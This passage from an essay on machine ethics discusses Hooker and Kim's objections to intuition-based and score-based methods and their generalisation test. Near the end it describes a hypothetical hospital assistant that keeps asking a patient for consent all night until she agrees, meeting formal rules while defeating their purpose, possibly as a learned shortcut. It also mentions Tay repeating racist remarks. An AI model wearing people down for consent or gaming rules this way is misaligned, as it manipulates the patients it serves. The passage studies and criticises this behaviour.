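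Kim and colleagues developed this approach partly because they distrust moral intuition as a source of rules. What people do or approve of cannot by itself establish what they ought to do, and it is sometimes appalling. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim raise related objections to the medical systems by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, which learned from cases labelled with ethicists' answers. Hooker and Kim argue that irrelevant details can change people's intuitions, that professional ethicists may be no more reliable than anyone else, and that the method is useless where ethicists disagree.

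Hooker and Kim also criticise the way these systems score duties. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, violating her autonomy has to score −10,001 to rule out the testimony. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it. This is a strong objection to adding up scores, though it doesn't affect a norm base that ranks one duty strictly above another.

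Kim and colleagues' own method also needs judgement. They don't try to defend their three principles in full or claim that they are exhaustive, and they work through their examples on paper without building a system. One example also shows a weakness in testing only whether an outcome is possible. The test permits a driver to brake hard for a pedestrian with another car close behind, because the second car could stop in time, even if that is improbable. Braking may well be right, but the test would give the same answer however likely the collision was.

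The result of the generalisation test also depends on how someone describes the agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. A plan to use it only for appointments with his boss in heavy traffic passes the test, because the situation is so rare that the city wouldn't bother to crack down. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real plan is to use it whenever being on time is important and he can get away with it, and that plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning.

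The same requirement helps show what was wrong with the assistant asking for consent all night. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the responsible agent, so the requirement applies to the programmer's plan: "If a yes from the patient would settle a request, keep asking until she says yes." If every assistant did this, hospitals would presumably stop accepting such answers as consent, and asking would no longer settle a request. The plan therefore fails the requirement, although every step complied with R1 to R5.

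This works only if the programmer planned the behaviour. If the assistant learned in training that repeated questions settle requests quickly, nobody chose the behaviour for a reason. The designers would first have to notice it in the logs and then decide whether they could justify it as a rule of their own.
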